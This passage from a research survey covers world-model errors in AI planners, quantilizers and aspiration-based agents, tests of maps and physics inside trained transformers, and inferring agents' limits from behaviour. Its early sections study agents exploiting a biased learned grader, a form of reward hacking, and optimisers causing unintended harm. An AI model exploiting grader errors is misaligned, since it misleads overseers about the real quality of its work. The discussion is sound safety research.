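Shortening the planning horizon also introduces a systematic error. If rewards are never negative, leaving out the later ones can only lower the predicted total. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari examine which features of an environment limit the loss when the model is accurate and the loss comes only from the short horizon.

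### Planners that exploit a model's errors

A planner exploits an error when it chooses a plan because the model wrongly predicts a good result. The maze planner that left out obstacle A did this when it chose the direct route. A planner that searches more plans is more likely to find such errors. Comparing the predictions of several models can reveal them, since models trained on different samples tend to differ most where data are scarce. *When to Trust Your Model* trains its policy on predictions from such a group of neural networks. But comparing models won't reveal an obstacle that all of them leave out.

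Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) studied a recent case in which the agents are language models that learn to do machine learning research. Checking an agent's solution normally means running its code, which is slow. The researchers had another language model predict the score instead, and treated its prediction $\hat r$ for a solution $\tau$ as

$$\hat r(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau),$$

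where $r$ is the real score, $b$ is bias and $\xi$ is noise. Bias here means whatever error would remain if the model graded the same solution many times. A model that is too generous to half of all solutions and equally harsh to the rest has no error on average, but training will move the agent towards the half it overrates.

They proved that after $T$ rounds of training with step size $\eta$, the gap between the best possible average score $J^\star$ and the agent's own is at most

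$$J^\star - E[J(\theta_T)] \le \Big(1-\frac{\eta\mu}{4}\Big)^{T}\Delta_0 + O(M^2B^2) + O(\eta V).$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the initial gap, $B$ is the largest bias, $V$ is the variance of the updates, including the noise, and $\mu$ and $M$ are constants of the training problem. The first term vanishes with training, and smaller steps reduce the third. The second term does not depend on $T$ or $\eta$, so more training or smaller steps will not remove it.

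Since this is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that every bias does harm. For example, if the model adds 0.1 to every score, training is unaffected, because it uses only differences between scores in the same group. The proof also assumes that training can stall only at a best policy, which is doubtful for large neural networks.

In the experiments, agents trained only on predicted scores did worse than agents trained on real ones. The table shows the average percentiles of the larger of two agents on the leaderboards of real competitions.

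| Training | GPU-hours | Machine learning tasks | Data science tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real scores | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predicted scores only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predicted scores with corrections | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

The biased model still provided more than half of the improvement in less than a third of the computing time. The shortfall fits the theorem, but noise may account for some of it, so it isn't direct evidence of exploitation. The pattern also didn't hold for a robot arm, which succeeded 39.2% of the time after training on uncorrected predictions and 38.3% after training on real outcomes. The predictions may have been more useful despite their errors because they included progress ratings at eight points in each attempt, while the real signal was a single success or failure.

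To correct the bias, Yang and colleagues obtained both predicted and real scores for about 10% of the groups of solutions and fitted a curve from one to the other. They proved that under certain conditions the bias term then shrinks as training goes on. But the curve can only rise or stay level, so it can't reverse the order when the model ranks a bad solution above a good one.

### Quantilization

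Another response is to limit how far the agent maximises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) announced such a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. Her example is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Its estimate of a plan's worth is wrong because it leaves out something people care about.

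A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $D$ of actions that are fairly safe, such as those people usually take. It ranks them by estimated value and picks at random from the top share $q$, in proportion to their probabilities under $D$. It can therefore take an action no more than $1/q$ times as often as $D$ does. If the actions have some unknown cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_a D(a)\,c(a),$$

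where $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of taking action $a$. If one in 10,000 plans by human traders would cause a crash, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ causes one at most 1% of the time, even if every such plan looks extremely profitable. A maximiser might cause one every time. According to a comment on *explained simply quantilizers*, Taylor also proved that an agent can't do better than quantilize if it knows nothing about the cost except a limit on its average under the base distribution.

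A satisficer that draws actions at random from $D$ and takes the first with an estimate in the top 10% is a quantilizer with $q=0.1$, so it has the same guarantee limiting the expected harm from a bad estimate. It still has the satisficer's curse. If all the actions are equally good and the estimates have standard normal errors, it overestimates the value of its choice by 1.75 on average.

The guarantee limits benefits just as it limits harms. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that an agent that imitates good people is very unlikely to take over the world, but just as unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. If people find a solution once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ finds it at most once in 10,000.

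The bound is also only as good as the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* argues that real actions can have astronomical benefits or harms, so a hundred times the average cost under $D$ may be unacceptable. It favours quantilization if some fairly common actions are much better than imitation, and plain imitation otherwise. Long tasks cause a further problem if the agent quantilizes each step separately. With ten steps and $q=0.1$, a particular sequence of actions can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under $D$. The agent can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but then it needs a base distribution over them. A reply in the comments on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

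### Aspiration-based designs

A satisficer may still maximise, because the best-looking plan is also good enough. The agent in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) can aim for an expected total with an upper limit as well as a lower one. With a single measure of success, it first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from its current situation. Its aspiration is an interval within this range. For each action, the agent shifts the interval to fit the range that would be achievable after that action, narrowing it if necessary. It then chooses randomly among actions, with probabilities that make the expected total meet the original aspiration, and repeats the procedure in the next situation.

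A satisficer's interval runs from its aspiration level to the maximum. As the interval narrows, its upper end can fall below the maximum still available. An agent that starts as a satisficer will therefore avoid maximising in some situations where an ordinary satisficer might maximise.

If the aspiration is feasible, the agent meets it on average, but only according to its own model. The model's errors also widen the range that seems feasible. With ten options that are all worth zero and standard normal errors, the range appears to run from about −1.54 to 1.54. An agent that aims for exactly 1 will expect 1 and get zero. This overestimate is smaller than the 1.53 for a satisficer with an aspiration level of 1, because the upper limit stops the agent from favouring the highest estimates. An agent that aims for zero has no error on average.

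Meeting an aspiration on average doesn't make a plan safe. An owner who wants an expected 16,000 dollars could hire a broker who reliably gets that much, or toss a coin between a plan that brings in 32,000 and one that brings in nothing. The designer has to add a criterion to rule out the coin toss, and the agent must apply it using the same inaccurate model.

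## Distortions measured in trained neural networks

Researchers can measure a learned model's errors directly if they know the environment exactly. They train a neural network on data from a street map, a game or a simulated solar system, and compare its predictions with the truth. Most of these studies use transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer receives a sequence of items, called tokens, and learns to predict the next one. Nobody has shown that these networks meet the standard of success required by the theorem on recoverable world models, so the theorem can't be used to determine how accurate they are.

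### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into sequences of tokens that gave a starting point, a destination, and a compass direction for each move. They trained neural networks on these sequences without providing the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from 91 million random walks.

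All three networks' preferred next turn was legal almost every time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. This suggests that the networks had learned the map, but a legal next move can be weak evidence of that. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four on a board with 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

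They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same onward journeys after both. The same-place score is the share of such pairs of routes for which the test found no difference in the accepted journeys. If two routes end in different places, some onward journeys are legal after only one of them. The different-place score is the share of these journeys that the network gets right. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's move with the legal move it rated least likely.

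| Training routes | Same-place score | Different-place score | Valid journeys, no detours | Detour at 10% of moves | Detour at 75% of moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 journeys from the random-walk network. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. They also drew a map from correct journeys with random errors inserted at the network's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the network's distortions.

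### A second look at the taxi networks

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the internal activity of the random-walk network. Each intersection has its own pattern of activity. For 99.6% of intersections, the patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network uses these patterns, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's position with that of another intersection next to the destination. In 200 test scenes, the network then chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted the pattern of a random intersection.

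They also tested whether the network predicted where moves lead. They could work out the correct next intersection from the network's internal state for 89% of legal moves from intersections they had not used to fit the test. In a stricter test, they inserted one intersection's pattern, supplied a move and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. It was the correct one for 77% of streets.

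The network still made an illegal move on 8.5% of test journeys. An error rate of about 0.15% per move would produce this figure on journeys of 60 moves. Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the errors to overlap between the patterns. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, another intersection's pattern can interfere with it, and the network may choose a move that is legal only at that other intersection. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. This was true of 0.1% of situations in ordinary training journeys but 5.4% of situations in the test. Strengthening the correct pattern after every move cut the share of journeys with an illegal move to 2.7%.

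The same-place score also depended on the difficulty of the remaining journey. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues checked, the network had the right intersection after both routes, although 94 pairs failed the test. Moving the destination farther away without changing the routes lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17.

This is strong evidence that the random-walk network has a good map. But a network that loses track of its position will predict the wrong consequences even with a perfect map. This happens mainly on one kind of journey, so it is a systematic distortion. That may also be why randomly scattered errors produced a better-looking map.

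The networks trained on shortest routes did much worse on the same test. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections with 90% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues had located the taxi correctly more than 90% of the time in these networks, but they used a different method and averaged over positions on test routes, so busy intersections counted for more. The random-walk network also had the most training data, but quantity alone probably doesn't explain its advantage, since the network trained on 31 million routes did no better overall than the one trained on 2.9 million.

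### Planetary orbits

A network can predict well on the task it learned and still fail to apply the underlying rule elsewhere. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. When it predicted a planet's position one step ahead in new systems, its average squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

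According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then repeated the exercise with about 10,000 simulated systems and used a computer search to find formulas that fitted the predicted forces. The search found a different formula in each of five samples, and three of the formulas did not include the distance. The same search found Newton's formula every time when it was run on the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

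Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for this, because a search for short formulas would also give varying results if the predictions followed no short formula. The network would also need the planet's mass to calculate the force, and an orbit doesn't reveal it, because light and heavy planets follow the same path around a much heavier sun. The researchers partly dealt with this by supplying two known forces from each test orbit. The poor predictions for our own solar system are better evidence, because the researchers rescaled those forces so that the planet's mass didn't matter.

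Three general-purpose language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also tested on a small version of the task. Each model received the full orbits of five planets and the force at 10 of the 450 points on each orbit, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most predictions for the other points were poor. This tests whether a model can recognise an unnamed quantity from ten examples per orbit, which is harder than applying a law it has been told to use. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

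*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause of the original failure. The orbit network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it had only partly learned this. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the network's internal codes for the tokens, they could explain only 86% of the variance, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this badly will have trouble calculating distances, and therefore forces.

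They then trained new networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each network could use. The table shows how much of the variance in each quantity they could predict from the networks' internal activity.

| Past positions available | Force | Size and shape of the orbit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

Given 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did, and continue along it. This method predicted orbits more accurately than the force-based one, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the training task favoured the description that leaves out the cause of the motion.

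The two descriptions should fail differently. After a passing star has deflected a planet and gone, a network that uses the last two positions and the sun's pull could predict the new orbit almost immediately. One that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would keep making errors until the old positions dropped out. Liu and colleagues did not test this case or whether the force-based network does better on new tasks. They also used a sun of fixed mass, so the quantity they called force depended only on the planet's position.

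### Situations with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues found a more specific error in networks trained on the board game Othello, which were worse at distinguishing two boards when the same moves were legal on both. They trained five types of network on 20 million games, after which each type's preferred move was legal at least 99% of the time. They then trained the networks further on small sets of randomly labeled boards and checked whether they gave different boards different labels on new examples. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves. The other four types showed the same pattern. A network trained to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves.

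The network thus partly merges situations that allow the same next move. This simplification does little harm if the only task is to make a legal move, but it can hurt performance if the task depends on the rest of the board. Before any training on games, the transformer scored 0.84 at telling boards apart, so learning the game made it worse at this. But the merging was incomplete. On a new task, judging which player had more pieces on the board, the transformer trained on games was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that training.

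The taxi network groups places in a similar way. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the network's internal pattern was closer to the average for its own group than to any other group's average. The network learned these groups early in training and only later learned to tell individual intersections apart. The grouping is useful because a network that confuses two intersections with the same legal moves will still make a legal move, and can recover its position from the places it passed earlier.

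Someone who knows which moves are legal in each situation can therefore predict which situations such a network will tend to confuse. The prediction is less useful for working out the consequences of those moves, because two intersections with the same exits can lead to different places.

### Moving objects on video

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested networks that generate video. They simulated simple scenes, such as a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in a curve. A network received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video. The researchers then measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

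For the ball at constant speed, the largest network trained in all three scenes had an average error of 0.012 after 3 million training videos. The measuring method alone produces an error of 0.010, so the network was almost as accurate as the method could measure. But with speeds or sizes outside the training range, its error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce the error in these new cases. A medium-sized network had an error of 0.433 after 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

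Kang and colleagues explain this by saying that the networks copy the closest training example instead of learning a general rule. They trained a network on videos of fast balls and their mirror images. When they then gave it a slow ball, the ball could reverse direction after the opening frames of the network's prediction. If a network copies its nearest example, it should predict too low a speed for a ball faster than any in training, and too high a speed for one slower than any in training. The average errors above can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the predicted speeds were too high or too low.

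When a new case resembled different training examples in different respects, the networks gave most weight to colour, followed by size, speed and shape. For example, a network trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball.

The networks did better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues chose four objects at a time from a set of eight, which gives 70 combinations. As they expanded the training set from 6 to 60 combinations, and from 600,000 to 6 million videos, the share of generated videos that were physically implausible fell from 67% to 10% for combinations left out of training.

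These networks learned only from simulated shapes and were fairly small, with at most 456 million parameters. They did not choose actions, so the study tested predictions of what happens next, not of what an action would change. Later work covers large video models that learn from real footage. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a generated video one point for each of five physical requirements it meets, including that objects do not pass through each other or float. A survey, *World Models* (2026), reports that current video models reproduce common regularities, such as objects falling, but do not strictly enforce physical laws. Tests of generated videos can be hard to interpret if the user describes the scene in words. An apple may fall in the video only because the text described it falling, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out.

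### Three questions about a stored detail

Tests of world models can disagree because they measure different things. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, distinguishes three:

- Reachability: could the network have learned the detail from its training signals?
- Admission: can researchers read the detail from the trained network's internal state?
- Assignment: if several sources could supply the detail, which one does the network use?

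In the orbit study, a planet's mass could not be inferred from its path around a heavy sun. In the taxi networks trained on shortest routes, most intersections fail the admission test. The red square's colour and shape are both visible in the opening frames, which raises the question of assignment.

In one of Vakalis's artificial environments, a hidden number controlled how strongly each observation resembled the previous one. A simple statistical method applied to the training inputs explained 81% of the number's variance, but Vakalis could not find the number in the states of networks that had learned to predict the next token. Using the number would have reduced their training error by only about 0.3%. When one of the networks also had to predict the number directly, its state explained 78% of the variance. With a different random start, the network memorised its training cases instead,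 until Vakalis gave the extra task ten times as much weight. So a network may leave out a detail present in its data if the detail contributes little to the training task. Vakalis calls this experiment exploratory, and it used a single environment.

Another experiment varied how many independent quantities a network had to predict, from one to four, in a world with four relevant variables. The network stored as many of these variables as it had quantities to predict. This fits the theory of value equivalence, in which a model needs fewer details if it has to predict fewer values accurately. The pattern held only for variables that the network did not already learn by reconstructing its observations.

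Vakalis also warns that a network can store a variable and still update it wrongly. For instance, it might store a ball's speed correctly but predict the wrong position for the ball. Researchers therefore need a further test of whether a network predicts the consequences of actions. Beckmann and colleagues ran one such test, in which they supplied a move and looked for the next intersection. The test used a fixed map on which each move had only one possible outcome, so it provides little evidence about networks that predict chance events.

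### Simplicity bias and shortcuts

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. One likely cause is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to pick up simple or easily available patterns first. The mechanism is visible in a very small invented learner that has to tell balls from squares. The correct answer $y$ is 1 for a ball and −1 for a square. The learner receives a colour signal $x_1$, which is 3 for red and −3 for blue, and a weaker outline signal $x_2$, which is 1 for round and −1 for square. Its prediction is $\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Both weights start at zero, and each training step changes them by

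$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y-\hat y)\,x_i,$$

averaged over the training examples, where $\eta$ is the step size.

Suppose every ball in training is red and every square is blue. The colour weight grows three times as fast as the outline weight, and it multiplies a signal three times as strong, so colour contributes nine times as much to the prediction. Learning stops when the error reaches zero, with colour contributing 0.9 and outline 0.1. If the learner then receives a red square, it predicts $0.9-0.1=0.8$ and classifies it as a ball.

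More examples of the same kind will never correct this, but exceptions will. If 10% of the training objects have the other colour, outline is the only perfect cue, and the learner will eventually rely on it alone. With a step size of 0.01, the learner takes about 160 steps to classify red squares correctly. If only 1% are exceptions, it takes about 1,630 steps, and a learner that stops training earlier will classify the other 99% of objects correctly but get every exception wrong.

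Researchers have also found competition between cues in large networks, though these are less simple. Vakalis cites work from 2020 by Shah and colleagues and by Hermann and Lampinen on networks that learn from labelled examples. Vakalis's own experiment on assignment gave a network two ways to learn the same quantity, one from single frames and a harder one from changes over time. Vakalis predicted in advance that the network would use the source whose removal would raise the training error more. It used the single frames in every run, even when removing the other source would have raised the error more. When the single frames were unavailable, the network learned from the changes over time, and its state then explained 90% of the variance in the quantity. The network's preference for the easier source is consistent with simplicity bias, although Vakalis does not claim to have identified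 the mechanism.

Other results limit what simplicity bias can explain. In the same family of experiments, Vakalis trained 20 networks under identical conditions near the point where the harder source begins to have an effect. Nine measurably learned from it and eleven did not, so knowing the data and the design would not have been enough to predict what a particular network would do. The ellipse-fitting network is also a poor example of a shortcut in the sense of an easy but inferior solution, since its method predicted orbits better than the force law did. The random-walk taxi network learned an accurate map even though much cruder rules would often have produced a legal move.

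A preference for simple patterns can also improve predictions when data are scarce, as merging the seasons did for the house owner. It does the most harm when two cues almost always agree in training but disagree afterwards.

### Predicting text and producing it

A language model can use the same probabilities to predict how someone else's text will continue and as its policy when it writes. A change that improves the policy can therefore make the predictions worse.

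Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared versions of the language models Llama 2 and OLMo before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. After the feedback training, the models were worse at predicting ordinary web text, scientific papers, news, and even conversations of the kind used to train chat assistants. Further training on the target texts did not close the gap.

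Feedback training can make a model better at predicting its own text but worse at predicting text written by people. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that people use two words equally often at some point in a sentence. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 on both people's text and its own. If feedback training raises the probability of the first word to 90%, the model's perplexity rises to 3.3 on people's text and falls to 1.4 on its own, where the first word now appears 90% of the time.

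Li and colleagues found this pattern in the real models. When a model with feedback training wrote its own text, it gave its most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the original models. It also reused phrases, and the most common ten-token sequence appeared in an average of 60 out of 100 answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent needs this predictability to write a long, coherent answer, because it has to predict roughly what it will do later. If so, the conflict between predicting and acting might remain under other training methods. Using separate models for the two tasks could avoid it.

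The evidence for a conflict in these models is good, but the claim that it is unavoidable is speculative. The study also measured predictions of text, and a model can be worse at predicting a journalist's next word without being worse at predicting what will happen if it deletes a file. The study by Yang and colleagues comes closer to testing predicted consequences, because a language model predicted the scores of machine learning solutions. However, the study mainly measured how these predictions affected training, not which solutions the model overrated.

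### Patterns across systems

In both the taxi and video studies, errors concentrated in cases that were rare or absent in training, but the causes differed. The taxi network had the right map but lost track of its position on it, whereas the video networks seem never to have learned a general rule. Knowing how common a case was in training therefore helps an observer predict where errors will occur, but not how to correct them.

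Networks also did better after training on more varied data. Training on random walks produced a better map than training on shortest routes, and training on more combinations of objects produced more plausible videos. Vafa and colleagues found the same in Othello, where a network trained on artificial games passed their same-place and different-place tests, but one trained on championship games did badly. Good players and efficient drivers avoid most of the available moves, so their records contain little information about where those moves lead.

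The networks grouped situations by legal moves in Othello, the taxi task and a simple world where an agent moves along a line. All three have a fixed list of legal moves, and the networks learned by predicting the next move, so the pattern may not extend to other kinds of training.

Some findings come from only one study each. Only Kang and colleagues report that colour counts for more than size, speed and shape, and a different set of videos might change that ranking. Vakalis tested the link between the number of prediction targets and the number of stored variables only in artificial environments. Liu and colleagues showed the switch from ellipses to forces only for simulated orbits.

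## Who can anticipate the errors

Researchers could measure the errors of the taxi and orbit networks because they had the true map and the true orbits. Someone who wants to anticipate the mistakes of a colleague or another driver usually has only a record of what that person did. The observer has to infer a limit, such as a poor memory, from that record and use it to predict future mistakes.

### From a mistake to the limit behind it

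People often infer the limits of someone's planning from their mistakes. If a neighbour walks all the way to the bus stop and then hurries home for their keys, we assume they didn't plan ahead. If they turn back after one step, it looks more like a slip. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) modelled these inferences. The agent in their model can go wrong in three ways. It may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, like someone who means to spell "pear" and spells "paer". It may plan only a few steps ahead, act on the partial plan and then plan again. Or it may carry out an action it didn't intend. The observer works out how likely the agent's actions would be under each possible goal and updates the probabilities of the goals by Bayes' rule.

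In one experiment, participants watched an agent in a maze try to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opened only one door. In one sequence, the agent used a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys it needed, and got stuck at the second. Participants recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the agent opened the first door, and the model gave the same result. A standard alternative model, which assumes that the agent plans perfectly but sometimes acts at random, shifted its estimate of the goal towards the yellow gem because the agent could still reach it.

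Over 16 sequences, the full model's inferences correlated at .87 with the average answers of 18 people. In a second task, where an agent spelled words with blocks, the correlation was .86 with 27 people. The researchers chose the model's settings to maximise these correlations, but the full model also did better than the alternatives under most other settings. It did slightly worse than simpler models on sequences that contained only slips.

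The experiments tested how people infer goals from mistakes that the researchers had designed, not whether anyone could forecast the agent's next mistake. The model could make such forecasts, though. For example, an agent that plans two steps ahead will tend to waste a key if it won't need it until the third step.

### Estimating attention and memory

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, extended the theory of construals, in which a planner represents only the parts of a task that are worth the effort. Their planner also has habits of attention. Each kind of object has a weight that makes the planner more or less likely to notice it, whatever its relevance. A driver from a warm region, for instance, may have a negative weight for ice. An observer who sees a route $\zeta$ estimates the weights $\lambda$ by

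$$\lambda^\star = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_\lambda \sum_C P(\zeta \mid C)\,\pi_\lambda(C),$$

where $\pi_\lambda(C)$ is the probability that a driver with those weights adopts construal $C$. The sum runs over all construals because the observer can't see which one the driver used.

The researchers tested this in a grid world where a car earns 100 points for reaching its goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. The car slips sideways 40% of the time on ice. They simulated 1,000 drivers with weights between −50 and 50 and observed 125 trips by each. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well but was less accurate for parked cars.

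The difference arises because the weights are on the same scale as the points. Drivers with weights of −50 and +50 for parked cars both notice one in the way, because overlooking it would lose them at least 100 points, so they take the same route. If the penalty for hitting a parked car were only 40 points, the driver with the −50 weight would usually overlook it, and an observer who had seen only the original trips could not have predicted this.

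Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring goals from behaviour, assumes that the agent's world model is correct. Banerjee and colleagues chose a scenario to show how the method can fail when that assumption is false. A driver who tended to overlook ice drove over two ice patches about equally often. The standard method could account for this only as a liking for ice. The best imitation it produced was more erratic than the driver, sometimes missed the goal and mostly avoided the second patch.

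In a more realistic simulator with ten recorded road scenes, twelve minutes of driving was enough to estimate three habits of attention. The drivers were again simulated, and the observer knew their goals and which habits to look for.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, inferred a limit on memory instead. Their agent has to look at an object in a side room, remember it and walk to the end of a corridor that has the same object. At every step, it loses each stored sighting with probability $\theta$. They trained a policy for each value of $\theta$. With perfect memory, the agent looks once and goes straight to the goal. At $\theta = 0.4$ it looks several times before leaving. At 0.7 it goes back to check after forgetting, and at 1 it guesses without looking.

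The observer considers eleven values of $\theta$. For each one, it simulates many memories that the agent might have, and after every move it gives more weight to the values that made the move likely. Its average error fell by 90% after 45 moves and was 0.009 after 100. In one run, the observer was slow to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 because the two values lead to similar moves.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that used these estimates. It mostly didn't intervene when agents had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones of the object shortly before the turn, and told the most forgetful where to go. This comes closer to anticipating mistakes, because a reminder is useful only before the wrong turn. But the observer knew the maze, the goal and how forgetting works, and the true $\theta$ was always one of the eleven candidates. Real people may forget in ways that none of the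 candidates describes.

### Goals and biases that fit the same behaviour

An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal has a much harder problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models an agent as a reward function $R$, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The paper proves that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any $\pi$ there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is.

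Suppose a house owner always accepts the first offer of at least 15,000 dollars. All of these descriptions fit:

| What the owner wants | How the owner plans |
| --- | --- |
| As much money as possible | Underestimates later offers |
| A quick sale at 15,000 or more | Perfectly |
| To do exactly what the owner does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
| As little money as possible | Makes the first owner's mistake and also gets every choice backwards |

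Preferring the simplest description favours the wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The third and fourth descriptions are among the simplest, because a program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce them. The last is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses two signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that any description people would find reasonable is more complicated, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, for which there is no agreed definition.

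Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Such an observer can predict everything the owner does in the same environment, but can't tell which actions are mistakes. That distinction matters for prediction when the environment changes. If offers started to arrive every minute instead of every day, an owner who wants a quick sale could wait for a better offer and still sell quickly, while an owner who underestimates later offers might still take the first offer. Observing the owner in new environments can distinguish these two descriptions, but it can't distinguish the first description from the last, because the two reversals always cancel out.

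The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, or beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Banerjee et al. and Zhu et al. avoided the problem by assuming that they knew the goal and that the agent planned well within its limit.

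An observer can avoid part of the problem by asking for forecasts. If the owner says that tomorrow's offer will be about $12,000, the observer can compare this with the actual offer without knowing what the owner wants. The observer still has to assume that the owner answers honestly and acts on the same forecast.

### Predicting choices in a changed environment

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out when the observer can at least rule out a choice. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the original environment and always takes the action that is best according to its own model.

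In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Of its patients, 40% have healthy blood pressure. All of these do well with A, and half do well with B. The system will now treat people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The past data don't show how the other 60% would respond to A or B if their blood pressure were healthy.

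| Treatment | Fewest who could do well | Most who could do well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 80% |

The ranges overlap, so the system might choose either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the past data equally well. In one, treatment A works for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned.

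The observer can rule out B only if B's best case is worse than A's worst case. Suppose a share $s$ of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates as before. A's worst case is then $s$ and B's best case is $1-s/2$, so if $s$ is above two thirds, the observer can predict that the system will choose A. In general, an agent is easier to predict in a new environment if it often met the same conditions in the old one.

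Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. In the original example, A could be up to 40 percentage points worse than B according to the system's model. If the system's learned probabilities can be wrong by a total of 0.1, this limit rises to 55 points. If the system pursues a substitute goal that is only sure to agree with the real one for 90% of patients who do well, the limit is 64 points. If the observer knows only that something will change the patients' blood pressure, the observer can't rule out any choice, whatever the past data.

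Prediction becomes easier if the observer can watch the agent in several environments or knows something about the causes involved, for example that blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause once we account for a measured variable.

To predict a mistake, the observer needs to know both which treatment the system will choose and which is actually better for people who take the second drug. The system is assumed to be right about its original patients, so the observer can tell that any error must concern conditions those patients didn't cover, but can't infer the direction of the error from this assumption.

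### Gaps that reveal unknown limits

The observers above knew which kind of limit to look for. *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) describes a way to discover limits that nobody has thought of. Researchers work out the best behaviour for a task, given the limits they know about, and compare it with what people do. A stable gap suggests that they have missed a limit. They add one that would explain the gap, work out the best behaviour again and look for the next gap.

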